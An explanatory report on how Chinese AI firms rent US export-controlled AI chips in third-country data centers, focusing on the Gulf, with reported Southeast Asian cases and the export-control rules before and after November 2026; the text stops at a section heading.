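# Chinese firms' remote use of export-controlled AI chips in Gulf data centers

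## How a company can use AI chips without importing them

Remote access to AI chips means using them over a network while they stay in someone else's data center. Companies worldwide buy computing this way because few can afford to build and equip their own data centers. Chinese companies have had a further reason to do so. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, such as Nvidia's H100, B200 and GB300, since October 2022, but until November 2026 its rules mostly let Chinese companies rent the same chips in third countries. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are now building some of the largest clusters of these chips outside the United States, which raises the question of whether Chinese firms do, could or should use them.

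The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the US controls aim to limit the computing that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI models, both civilian and military. A rented chip trains a model as well as a purchased one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the controls, said it wanted a new rule in November 2026 to keep companies from getting around the restrictions through data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026).

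### One training job, from lease to download

In a hypothetical but realistic case, a company in Shanghai wants to train a language model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. It signs a three-month lease for 1,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi with an operator, the company that runs the data center or cloud and sells its capacity. The operator sets aside 125 eight-chip servers, links them with a fast internal network and sends the customer login credentials. So far, only the contract and the payment have crossed a border.

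The customer then sends in its data and code. Seven trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) take up about 28 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over six hours. A customer without a fast connection can send hard drives instead.

The engineers start the run from their desks in Shanghai. Their software spreads the model and the text across the 1,000 chips. Each chip calculates how the parameters should change to predict its share of the text a little better, and the chips pool their results over the internal network. The software then adjusts the parameters and moves on to the next batch. The cycle repeats hundreds of thousands of times while the engineers monitor the error rate. When a chip fails, they restart from the last saved copy while the operator's technicians replace the part.

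Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so this run needs about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. If the chips sustain 40 percent of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is fairly typical, the run takes about 86 days.

When training ends, the customer wants only the weights, the trained values of the model's parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes and can be sent to Shanghai over the same line in about two minutes. The operator then wipes the disks and rents the chips to another customer. The chips have not moved, but the company now has a model in China that it can copy freely and run on any hardware it owns, including hardware not subject to US export controls.

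The US also tried for a while to control model weights. In January 2025 BIS created a control on the weights of certain advanced models as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Trade Compliance Resource Hub, in *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), advised providers of rented computing to ask, in some cases, whether the customer meant to export its trained model. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and according to Morrison Foerster the November 2026 rule removed the entry for weights from the control list. Nearly all the legal restrictions therefore apply to the chips and what people use them for, and very few apply to exporting the trained model.

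### Who controls the hardware

People use "renting chips" for several arrangements, and someone judging a rental has to know which one is on the table.

In an ordinary cloud, the operator owns the servers and divides them into virtual machines, which customers rent by the hour. Several customers may share one physical server without knowing it. The operator controls the software beneath every virtual machine, so it can measure use closely and shut a customer off at any moment. This arrangement suits small experiments and the everyday running of finished models, but usually not a training run on a thousand chips, which needs whole servers close together on the fastest network available.

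Customers can also lease a dedicated cluster, or "bare metal". The operator still owns, houses and repairs the chips, but it hands over entire servers without a virtual layer, and the customer installs all the software, including the operating system. The Shanghai company had this kind of lease. The operator can always cut the power or the network connection, but it sees much less of what runs on the machines than it would with ordinary cloud machines, unless the contract lets it install monitoring tools. Both arrangements are forms of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent raw computing capacity and run their own software on it.

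In colocation, the customer owns the servers and rents floor space, electricity, cooling and a network connection from the data center. The data center's operator may be able to enter the room but not log in to the servers. This is the most familiar case for export control, because someone has to ship the chips into the country for the customer, and the rules on shipments apply.

A company can also use a finished model through an interface, usually an API (application programming interface). The company's software sends a question over the internet and gets an answer back. The model's provider chooses and runs the chips and keeps the model's weights. Some providers let customers adjust a private copy of a model with their own data, but that copy normally stays with the provider too. A Chinese customer of such a service can use the output of advanced chips but cannot train a model of its own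 design on them.

Real deals often combine these arrangements. One company may own the building, a second may own the servers, and a third may rent the servers and sell time on them to customers the building's owner has never met. *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (Arab News, 2026) reports one such deal in the Gulf, between Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, and Nebius, which itself sells AI computing. Nebius's customers at that site will be at least one step removed from Humain. A reviewer therefore needs to identify both who controls the chips and who knows the customer, since these may be different companies.

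### The vocabulary of export control

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exports, reexports and in-country transfers of civilian and dual-use goods. They developed around physical goods. In *§ 734.13 Export*, BIS defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, with some additions for technology, source code and spacecraft. Shipping a server from Texas to Abu Dhabi is an export, and later trucking it to Riyadh is a reexport, which is a shipment from one foreign country to another.

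An in-country transfer takes place inside a single foreign country. A 2015 BIS explanatory page, *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)*, described it as a shipment, transmission or release from one person to another. The regulation itself, *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*, in its present form since 2016, defines it as "a change in end use or end user" within the same country. Under that definition, a chip can be transferred without leaving its rack. A rental fits the definition awkwardly because it changes who benefits from the chip but not its owner or location.

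BIS stresses in the same guidance that an item of US origin stays subject to the EAR however many times it is resold or moved. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to foreign-made goods made using certain US technology or software. Morrison Foerster notes that, for advanced computing chips, this rule now applies to destinations worldwide. An Emirati company that buys Taiwanese-made Nvidia servers from a Singaporean dealer is therefore still handling goods under US jurisdiction.

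A license is permission from BIS for a transaction that the EAR would otherwise forbid. Sellers determine whether a shipment needs one by checking the item's export control classification number (ECCN) against the destination. The ECCN is 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. A license exception lets sellers proceed without applying if the deal meets set conditions. BIS reviews applications under a published policy that may favor approval or denial. It can change these policies quickly, and in January 2026 it changed the one for certain semiconductors in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

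Export rules sort destinations into country groups, and three matter for chips: D:1 (countries that raise national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo). China is in D:5, Hong Kong counts as part of China, and the chip rules list Macau alongside the group. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and the smaller Gulf monarchies are in D:4. The November 2026 rule restored the license requirement for advanced chips going to all three groups, so a shipment to the Gulf needs a license unless an exception covers it. One exception has covered the UAE government and approved companies since July 2026.

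Some license requirements depend on what the buyer will do with an item, even if the destination alone would not require a license. These end-use controls are in part 744 of the EAR, along with controls on particular end users. The best-known end-user control is the Entity List, a list of companies and institutions to which most sales of any item under the EAR need a license. The November 2026 rule on remote access is an end-use control that requires a license for advanced chips when the person who ships or transfers them has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center providing significant computing to Chinese-headquartered companies.

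Under the EAR, "knowledge" of a circumstance includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", as quoted by NYU Compliance & Enforcement. Officials may infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded the facts, so a seller who deliberately avoids asking questions can still have "knowledge". BIS therefore tells companies, in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, to look for "red flags", meaning circumstances that suggest an improper buyer, use or destination.

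The last term is the headquarters test. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, is headquartered in China, wherever the unit that buys or rents is located. BIS began applying this test to chip sales in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), after Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had become an obvious way around a rule based only on destination. A Dubai subsidiary of a Shenzhen company therefore counts as Chinese, and the license requirement still applies if it buys servers in its own name and colocates them. The Shanghai office of an American company is not Chinese under the test, but shipments to it face the destination controls because it is in a D:5 country.

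The nationality of a company's founders, engineers or investors does not determine whether it passes the test either. A startup with Chinese founders and a real head office in Singapore passes the test as written. This makes people uneasy because a head office is much easier to move than a research team.

### Putting a number on computing power

US rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

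TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

The formula in the regulation is based on multiply-accumulate steps, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Each step counts as two operations, so some versions of the formula begin with a 2.

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. On 16-bit numbers it runs at half the speed, about 989 trillion operations per second, so the TPP comes out the same. The formula multiplies by bit length so that a manufacturer cannot make a chip look weaker or stronger by quoting its speed at another precision. If the results differ between precisions, the highest one counts. The calculation must also use the chip's "dense" speed. Nvidia advertises about twice that speed for calculations in which the chip can skip over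 zeros, and using that number would make the TPP about twice too high.

A TPP of 4,800 is enough on its own to bring a data center chip under the strictest part of entry 3A090. Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, has a TPP more than three times that high.

License applicants must calculate the TPP of a group of chips by adding up the TPP of every integrated circuit, according to the EAR text that CustomsMobile reproduces. An eight-chip server comes to about 127,000, and the Shanghai company's 1,000 chips come to about 15.8 million, which is above the November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million. TPP measures speed, not length of use, so a cluster has the same TPP whether a customer rents it for a weekend or for two years, even though the longer rental allows several hundred times as much work.

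### What the Gulf states are building

Developers usually measure the size of an AI data center in watts because electricity limits how many chips it can hold more than floor space does. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that would begin with a 1-gigawatt data center, and described it as the largest such deployment outside the United States (*UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The leader of the project's consortium is G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

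The first gigawatt is a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE. Under the partners' 2025 plan, G42 builds it, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. An American company would then decide, at least in the first instance, who can use the machines, while an Emirati company with close ties to the state owns the site.

Very little of the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi was ready for customers to rent in late 2026. The builders had promised the first 200 megawatts, 4 percent of the full campus, for that year. In June, TradeArabia still expected the first phase to be operational before the end of December (*Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). On November 17, a press release on IT Business Net still described the 200 megawatts as "supposed to be live this year" (*Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country*, 2026). The UAE does have other advanced chips,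 including those that Microsoft runs there under earlier US licenses.

The campus may also differ considerably from the original plan. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Six people familiar with the matter later told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Four of them said that the single 26-square-kilometer site would likely become a network of data centers across the country, and officials were considering putting some of it underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Two of the sources expected the first phase to go ahead at the original site with extra protection, so the uncertainty mostly concerns the other 4 gigawatts.

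In Saudi Arabia the main builder is Humain, which belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts and was looking for an initial $2.5 billion from investors in September 2026, according to the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah, in *Gulf data center projects go ahead despite the risks of war* (2026, in Arabic). The contracts behind that total are at a much earlier stage:

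- On the Red Sea coast, Humain and its partner DataVolt had only begun to build the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus in September, as MEED reported in *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).
- A Saudi contractor's order from Humain grew in August from 50 to 250 megawatts, to be built in phases, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* (2026).
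- In Riyadh, Humain was still inviting bids in October for a 100-megawatt site with an estimated cost of $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

In November, another press release, *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026), on IT Business Net, contrasted a figure of 467 megawatts with the gigawatts in Saudi announcements. Even if all 467 megawatts were already powering AI chips, which is doubtful given the state of these projects, they would amount to less than 8 percent of Humain's plan.

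One Saudi deal suggests who the first customers are. In October, Humain announced up to 84 megawatts of additional capacity with Nvidia, 50 of which will go to an American customer that The National could not name (*Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). Humain says the whole expansion will comprise about 27,000 chips and plans the first deployments for the last quarter of 2026 (EconoTimes, *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*, 2026).

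Those numbers work out to roughly 3 kilowatts per chip, so the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi could power some 64,000 chips, and the full 5 gigawatts about 1.6 million. The hypothetical lease of 1,000 chips would need around 3 megawatts, or 1.5 percent of the first 200. A Chinese customer could therefore train a substantial model on a small share of the capacity the two countries expect to switch on first, without waiting for the rest to be built.

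## What Chinese firms are reported to have rented, and where

Nearly all the documented cases of Chinese companies renting advanced AI chips abroad are in Southeast Asia, especially Malaysia, and there is much less evidence of it in the Gulf. Most of the cases come from newspaper reports that rely on unnamed sources, because neither the customers nor the operators publish their leases.

News stories use the word "access" for deals at very different stages, and evidence that a deal reached one stage is weak evidence that it reached the next. In talks, a customer asks what an operator could supply and at what price, and often nothing follows. A signed lease commits both sides and may leave records such as a contract, a deposit or a company filing, but the chips may arrive a year later or not at all. Capacity is installed once the servers are running and the customer can log in. Customs records,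 inspections and monthly bills can help to show this. A completed training run is the hardest to establish, because it requires linking a particular model to particular machines, which usually only the developer's engineers and perhaps the operator can do.

### ByteDance and Aolani Cloud in Malaysia

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. The B200, part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, is more than twice as fast as an H100. The chips come in 500 racks of 72 and cost around $2.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's retelling of the report, *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Aolani Cloud, an operator founded in late 2023, would own and run them and get the racks from Aivres, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips.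 ByteDance wanted the cluster for research and development outside China, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). In theory, a cluster that size could finish the Shanghai company's hypothetical 86-day training run in about a day.

The Journal relied on company registry documents and people familiar with the arrangements. Aolani's spokesperson told the paper that the company was operating with roughly $100 million worth of hardware. The new cluster would be worth 25 times that, and it was not clear who was funding it. Initial payments had reportedly gone out, which suggests that the parties had started to carry out the deal but does not show that 36,000 chips were working.

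The evidence for a smaller lease is stronger. Aolani has leased H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025, so at least some capacity was installed and available to ByteDance. At roughly $250,000 per eight-chip server, $100 million would buy at most about 400 servers, or 3,200 chips, which is less than a tenth of the planned number.

Nvidia had no objection to the larger plan. Its spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the export rules are designed to allow companies to build and run clouds outside the controlled countries, and that Nvidia clears every cloud partner before it can receive products. Nvidia was right about the law at the time. But its statement does not confirm the size of the cluster or that it was delivered, and Nvidia profits from such sales.

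ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia. The Decoder describes this as parallel talks, and the reports do not mention a signed lease.

### Qwen and Doubao

In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their most advanced models in Southeast Asian data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*. Qwen is Alibaba's family of language models and Doubao is ByteDance's. Both companies leased computing power from non-Chinese operators in Singapore and Malaysia. Operators in Singapore said that Chinese demand had grown since April 2025, when Washington tightened its limits on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

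According to Techzine, the newspaper's sources had direct knowledge, which makes the report fairly strong evidence that Chinese developers train important models offshore. It is much less useful for judging any particular lease, since the retellings identify no building, number of chips or individual training run. The phrase "at least in part" could mean that a developer runs a few experiments abroad or does nearly all of its training there.

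Private data cannot leave China, so companies fine-tune models on Chinese users' data there, even if they trained the base model elsewhere. They can also serve the finished model on chips made by Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Among the leading developers, only DeepSeek still trained its models inside China, having stockpiled Nvidia chips before the US bans.

### Hard drives to Kuala Lumpur

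In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data. They rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data center to process it, according to Asia Times. The Journal said the trip did not appear to break any law.

At the usual eight chips per server, 300 servers hold 2,400 chips. If these were H100s, they could complete the Shanghai company's run in about 36 days. The details make it likely that the capacity was installed and the engineers used it. But the account doesn't name the engineers' employer or the operator, so an outsider can't check it against filings or ask what happened to the model.

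### INF Tech in Indonesia

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in a data center in Jakarta. The Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison had bought the chips, in 32 racks, for roughly $100 million. INF Tech told the newspaper that it did no military research and complied with US export controls. This cluster is separate from the one that ByteDance was considering in Indonesia.

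The case is unusual because the operator was an established telecom company with millions of ordinary customers rather than a young company with one large client. The report suggests that the hardware was bought with a known Chinese user in mind, but it does not identify any model that INF Tech trained there.

The racks for Indosat also came from Aivres. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that Aivres has ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US blacklist. Aivres was also the supplier in the ByteDance plan and a major seller to the operator with the most extensive documentation.

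### Megaspeed and Alibaba

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer and took its present name in 2023. Its total assets grew about 90-fold during 2024, to almost $3 billion, according to the Associated Press story *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (ABC News, 2026). It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Huang is Megaspeed's former chief executive.

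Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, states as fact that Megaspeed rents computing in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. Coverage often conflates this with a separate claim, which Megaspeed denies, that it helped move the chips themselves into China.

The evidence on renting comes largely from internal Megaspeed records that Reuters reviewed. They contain 110 entries from 2024 and 2025, totaling about $13.3 billion. That figure includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals, so it greatly overstates Megaspeed's rental revenue. The recurring customer is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns.

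Apex's entries include monthly computing agreements of around $14 million to $16 million each in late 2024. These entries are the best sign of working capacity in the records, because customers rarely agree to monthly service on machines that are not yet running. The largest entries, from March 2025, are refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. Each works out to about $3.45 million per unit, roughly the price of a full 72-chip rack. If each unit is a rack, the two deposits together would cover about 76,000 chips, twice ByteDance's planned cluster. But both entries amend the same agreement, which runs to March 2028, so one may partly replace the other.

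Some of Apex's agreements match hardware that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered from Aivres:

- Apex had a $445 million agreement involving 2,248 computing modules. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips for $547 million.
- A $1.1 billion supplementary agreement added 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (one petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 units in July 2025 at a price that again fits full racks. Such a rack performs about 180 petaflops in dense 16-bit arithmetic, and 249 × 180 is exactly 44,820.

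These matches are inferred from the published numbers, but two of them are hard to attribute to chance. They suggest that Speedmatrix ordered the machines to rent them to Alibaba. Alibaba was also more than an ordinary customer. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) and Reuters both reported a financing link, and the filings that Reuters reviewed show that Apex provided the money to Speedmatrix.

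It is doubtful that the 249 GB300 units Speedmatrix ordered in July 2025 ever arrived. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list the month before, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Reuters could not establish which transactions went through, who ultimately used all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the US licenses that some deals may have required.

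The evidence that chips were installed is stronger for the older models. Speedmatrix's main orders for H100 and H200 servers total 6,516 machines, or about 52,000 chips. Malaysia's trade ministry says Speedmatrix imports its own servers and AI chips for use in data centers it rents (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). The ministry described its visits to these sites as routine and denied having cleared the company.

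The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. YTL owns the building, and Megaspeed's records list a seven-year, $897 million agreement with a YTL company for 96 megawatts. YTL Power denied helping China obtain Nvidia chips and said it complied with Malaysian law and US trade controls (SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026)). Both accounts could be true, since a landlord can follow the rules while its tenant sells computing to a Chinese company. Another landlord, DayOne, cut ties with Speedmatrix after the US blacklisting, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

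Together, the ministry's statement, the monthly agreements and the newspaper reports make it likely that Alibaba used a large installed cluster in Malaysia. None of them shows which models, if any, it trained there.

The US government mainly suspects diversion and began investigating in 2024. In November 2026, BIS put Apex, Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and four related companies on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS does not state in the rule that a diversion occurred. Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025, partly over possible false declarations about server purchases, and found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed a crime.

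Bloomberg reported in late November that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's former chief executive. If the report is right, those chips were physically diverted to China rather than accessed remotely. The link to her does not prove that the chips came from Megaspeed.

Megaspeed calls its business "legitimate and lawful" and has hired outside lawyers to investigate. Alibaba says it will fight the listing and that Apex "never diverted" restricted chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*. That denial does not address whether Apex rented computing from Megaspeed. Such rentals were mostly lawful at the time.

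### Moonshot and the rush of November 2026

Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, usually brings out a major release every six months. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the company would expect to need at least twice as long without access to computing abroad. The same article reports that the new US restrictions could delay the next flagship model of Z.AI, another Chinese developer, into 2027. That model was already behind schedule, partly because American companies had become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers.

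The estimate is good evidence that Moonshot depends on chips abroad, because a company with enough computing power at home would not expect such a delay. But it doesn't show where the chips are, how many there are or who operates them. The article neither connects them to the Gulf nor rules it out.

Other Chinese companies tried to secure overseas capacity just before the rules changed. Three people told Reuters that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to lock in Nvidia chips abroad, and that some companies had contacted operators about reserving them (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026). Smaller labs were considering approaching operators in Southeast Asia. These plans were still under discussion when the story appeared, a week before the November 2026 rule took effect.

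The Information found that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, along with many smaller cloud providers in the United States, Europe and Asia, were offering Chinese companies Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. A Chinese customer could therefore have rented directly from an American operator.

The cases compare as follows.

| Customer | Operator and place | Chips | First reported | Furthest stage with good evidence |
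|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | H100s, probably 3,200 at most | Wall Street Journal, March 2026 | Installed capacity |
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | Wall Street Journal, March 2026 | Deal with initial payments |
| ByteDance | Unnamed, Indonesia | Over 7,000 B200s | Wall Street Journal, March 2026 | Talks |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Non-Chinese operators, Singapore and Malaysia | Unknown | Financial Times, November 2025 | Training of named model families, from unnamed sources |
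| Unnamed Chinese company | Unnamed, Malaysia | About 2,400 | Wall Street Journal, June 2025 | Installed capacity in use |
| INF Tech | Indosat, Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | Wall Street Journal, November 2025 | Hardware bought for the customer |
| Alibaba, through Apex | Megaspeed, mainly Malaysia | Up to about 52,000 H100s and H200s, plus Blackwell orders | Several outlets, November and December 2026 | Installed capacity for the older chips, signed agreements for the rest |
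| Moonshot | Unknown | Unknown | The Business Times, November 2026 | Reliance on overseas chips, from unnamed sources |

### In the Gulf, talks but no confirmed training run

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a Chinese company training a model on advanced AI chips in the Gulf, and no public record of a signed lease between a Chinese AI developer and a named Gulf operator.

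The most direct evidence is a January 2026 Wall Street Journal report, which Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* summarizes. According to the report, Chinese AI companies had begun negotiating access to Rubin, the generation of Nvidia chips after Blackwell, in data centers outside China, particularly in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. The companies had already rented Blackwell chips abroad and found it costly and awkward, but they did not expect Chinese chips to catch up soon.

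This account is evidence of little more than interest in the region. Nvidia had introduced Rubin only that month, so the companies were negotiating over machines that were not yet available to rent. The account does not name a Gulf operator or give the number of chips. "The Middle East" also includes countries other than the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

Both sides have good commercial reasons to want such deals. In *The Landlord Question*, Marks, a fellow at the Arab Gulf States Institute, presents rentals to Chinese companies in Saudi Arabia as something that may happen, not something that already has. He argues that these companies would be the most natural customers to fill Saudi data centers. They are short of computing, while the leading American labs have committed most of their training through 2027 to other suppliers. Saudi electricity for cloud computing costs about 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour,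 compared with an average of around 9 cents for American industry. One Saudi research center estimates that the total cost of building and running a data center is 30 percent lower in the kingdom. Humain has said that it will not build on Chinese technology, but Marks notes that this would not stop it from renting American chips to Chinese customers.

Chip supply has so far limited such rentals in the Gulf. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would have more chips than either allotment. A Chinese tenant of that size in the Gulf would have used up one company's entire allotment, and Nvidia and the American partners would almost certainly have noticed.

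### Alibaba Cloud's data centers in Dubai

Alibaba Cloud opened its first data center in Dubai in 2016 and announced a second in October 2025 (Dubai Media Office, *Alibaba Cloud Launches Second Data Center in Dubai*, 2025). The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) reports that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have set up data centers and other digital infrastructure across Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain.

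The Dubai announcement describes services and customers but does not mention what chips the sites contain. Wio Bank, a digital bank in the UAE, signed a memorandum of understanding to develop banking agents with Alibaba's Qwen models, which the Dubai sites would host. A healthcare billing company uses Qwen to build an agent for insurance claims and medical coding. Such work mostly involves running finished models, which takes far fewer chips than training a large one and can often be done on older or weaker chips, including Chinese ones.

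Alibaba would also have had trouble lawfully filling these buildings with advanced Nvidia chips. Under the headquarters test, its Dubai business counts as Chinese, so suppliers have needed a US license to send it such chips since late 2023. Alibaba could still own chips it bought before then or rent newer ones from a Gulf operator, but there is no public evidence of either.

The Dubai sites therefore show that a Chinese cloud company has staff, customers and network connections in the UAE, but they are not an example of a Chinese developer renting a Gulf operator's chips. In the cases Alibaba Cloud announced, it is the operator and its customers are mostly local.

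### Why a Gulf rental could leave few traces

Much of what is known about Chinese firms' rentals in Southeast Asia comes from sources that are weaker or missing in the Gulf. Reporters traced Megaspeed's finances through company filings in Singapore. Someone gave Reuters access to Megaspeed's internal records, and investigations by two governments produced further statements. The largest Gulf operators belong to the state or have close ties to it, and local newspapers seldom investigate such companies.

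Gulf data center operators keep quiet even about customers who raise no export-control problem. Humain, for example, did not name the American customer for its latest expansion, although an American tenant is good publicity. A Chinese tenant would have much more reason to ask for confidentiality.

Even a published contract might not reveal the final user if the customer is a reseller such as Nebius. The developer can also release a model without saying where it was trained, and the weights look the same whether the training took place in Riyadh, Johor or Shanghai.

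A cluster like the one ByteDance wants in Malaysia would need about 110 megawatts at the roughly 3 kilowatts per chip in Humain's latest plan, more than half the capacity of the first phase in Abu Dhabi. Contractors, suppliers and American partners would all know about it, and the newspapers that found the Malaysian cases have been watching the Gulf closely. The lack of reports from them is fairly strong evidence against a Chinese rental on that scale, but very weak evidence against a lease as small as the Shanghai company's 1,000 chips, which could pass through a reseller.

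The November 2026 rule may produce better evidence. It gives data centers that already serve Chinese customers above its threshold 90 days to get a license (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). That period ends in mid-February 2027. An application from a Gulf operator would be the first official sign of an existing rental there, but the public may not learn of it because BIS keeps license applications confidential.

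## Why renting was mostly lawful before November 2026

A Gulf operator that rented advanced chips to a Chinese company before November 19, 2026 usually did not break US law by signing the lease. Until then, US export controls dealt with where chips went and who received them, and a customer who uses chips remotely from China does not receive them.

The exceptions depend on facts that a lease may not show, such as the license under which the chips entered the country or who really paid for them. A reviewer should therefore check how the chips reached the data center before examining the customer.

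### A login is not an export

BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

Renting was mostly lawful because the EAR apply to items. An item is a commodity (a physical good), software, or technology, meaning the information someone needs to develop, make or use a good. A license requirement arises when someone exports, reexports or transfers an item, so whether a rental needed a license depended on whether a controlled item moved or changed hands.

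Nothing that moves under the Shanghai company's hypothetical lease in Abu Dhabi is such an item. The chips were already in the building and stay there. The training text and code come from China and belong to the customer. The weights go back to China, but they are the customer's own product, and BIS never enforced the only US control that ever covered weights. The operator sells time on a running machine, along with electricity, cooling and repairs, all of which are services.

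US law does control services in other fields. Treasury Department sanctions generally forbid Americans to provide services to a sanctioned company, and the arms export rules require approval before an American firm trains a foreign army to use US weapons. The EAR's nearest equivalent is much narrower and mainly restricts what Americans may do to support foreign weapons programs and military intelligence. The government could have controlled rented computing as a service but had not.

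BIS took a similar view of software. According to Wiley Rein, a company that let foreigners remotely use a program on a US server was not exporting it, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. Likewise, an operator that rents out chips and also sends its customer controlled software or technical data may need a license for that transfer, even if it needs none for the computing.

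The opinions have weaknesses as a defense. An advisory opinion answers a particular question on particular facts, and BIS can change its interpretation. BIS also issued both opinions years before the 2022 chip controls, when it had no reason to consider a Chinese company renting thousands of AI chips in a third country.

However, BIS did consider that case in October 2023. A commenter had said that the 2022 controls might give China access to the equivalent of a supercomputer through IaaS. According to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025), BIS replied that it was "concerned" about this and was still evaluating a regulatory response. This is better evidence than the older opinions, because BIS presumably would not still be considering how to restrict this access if it believed it had already done so.

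### A Chinese company's own servers

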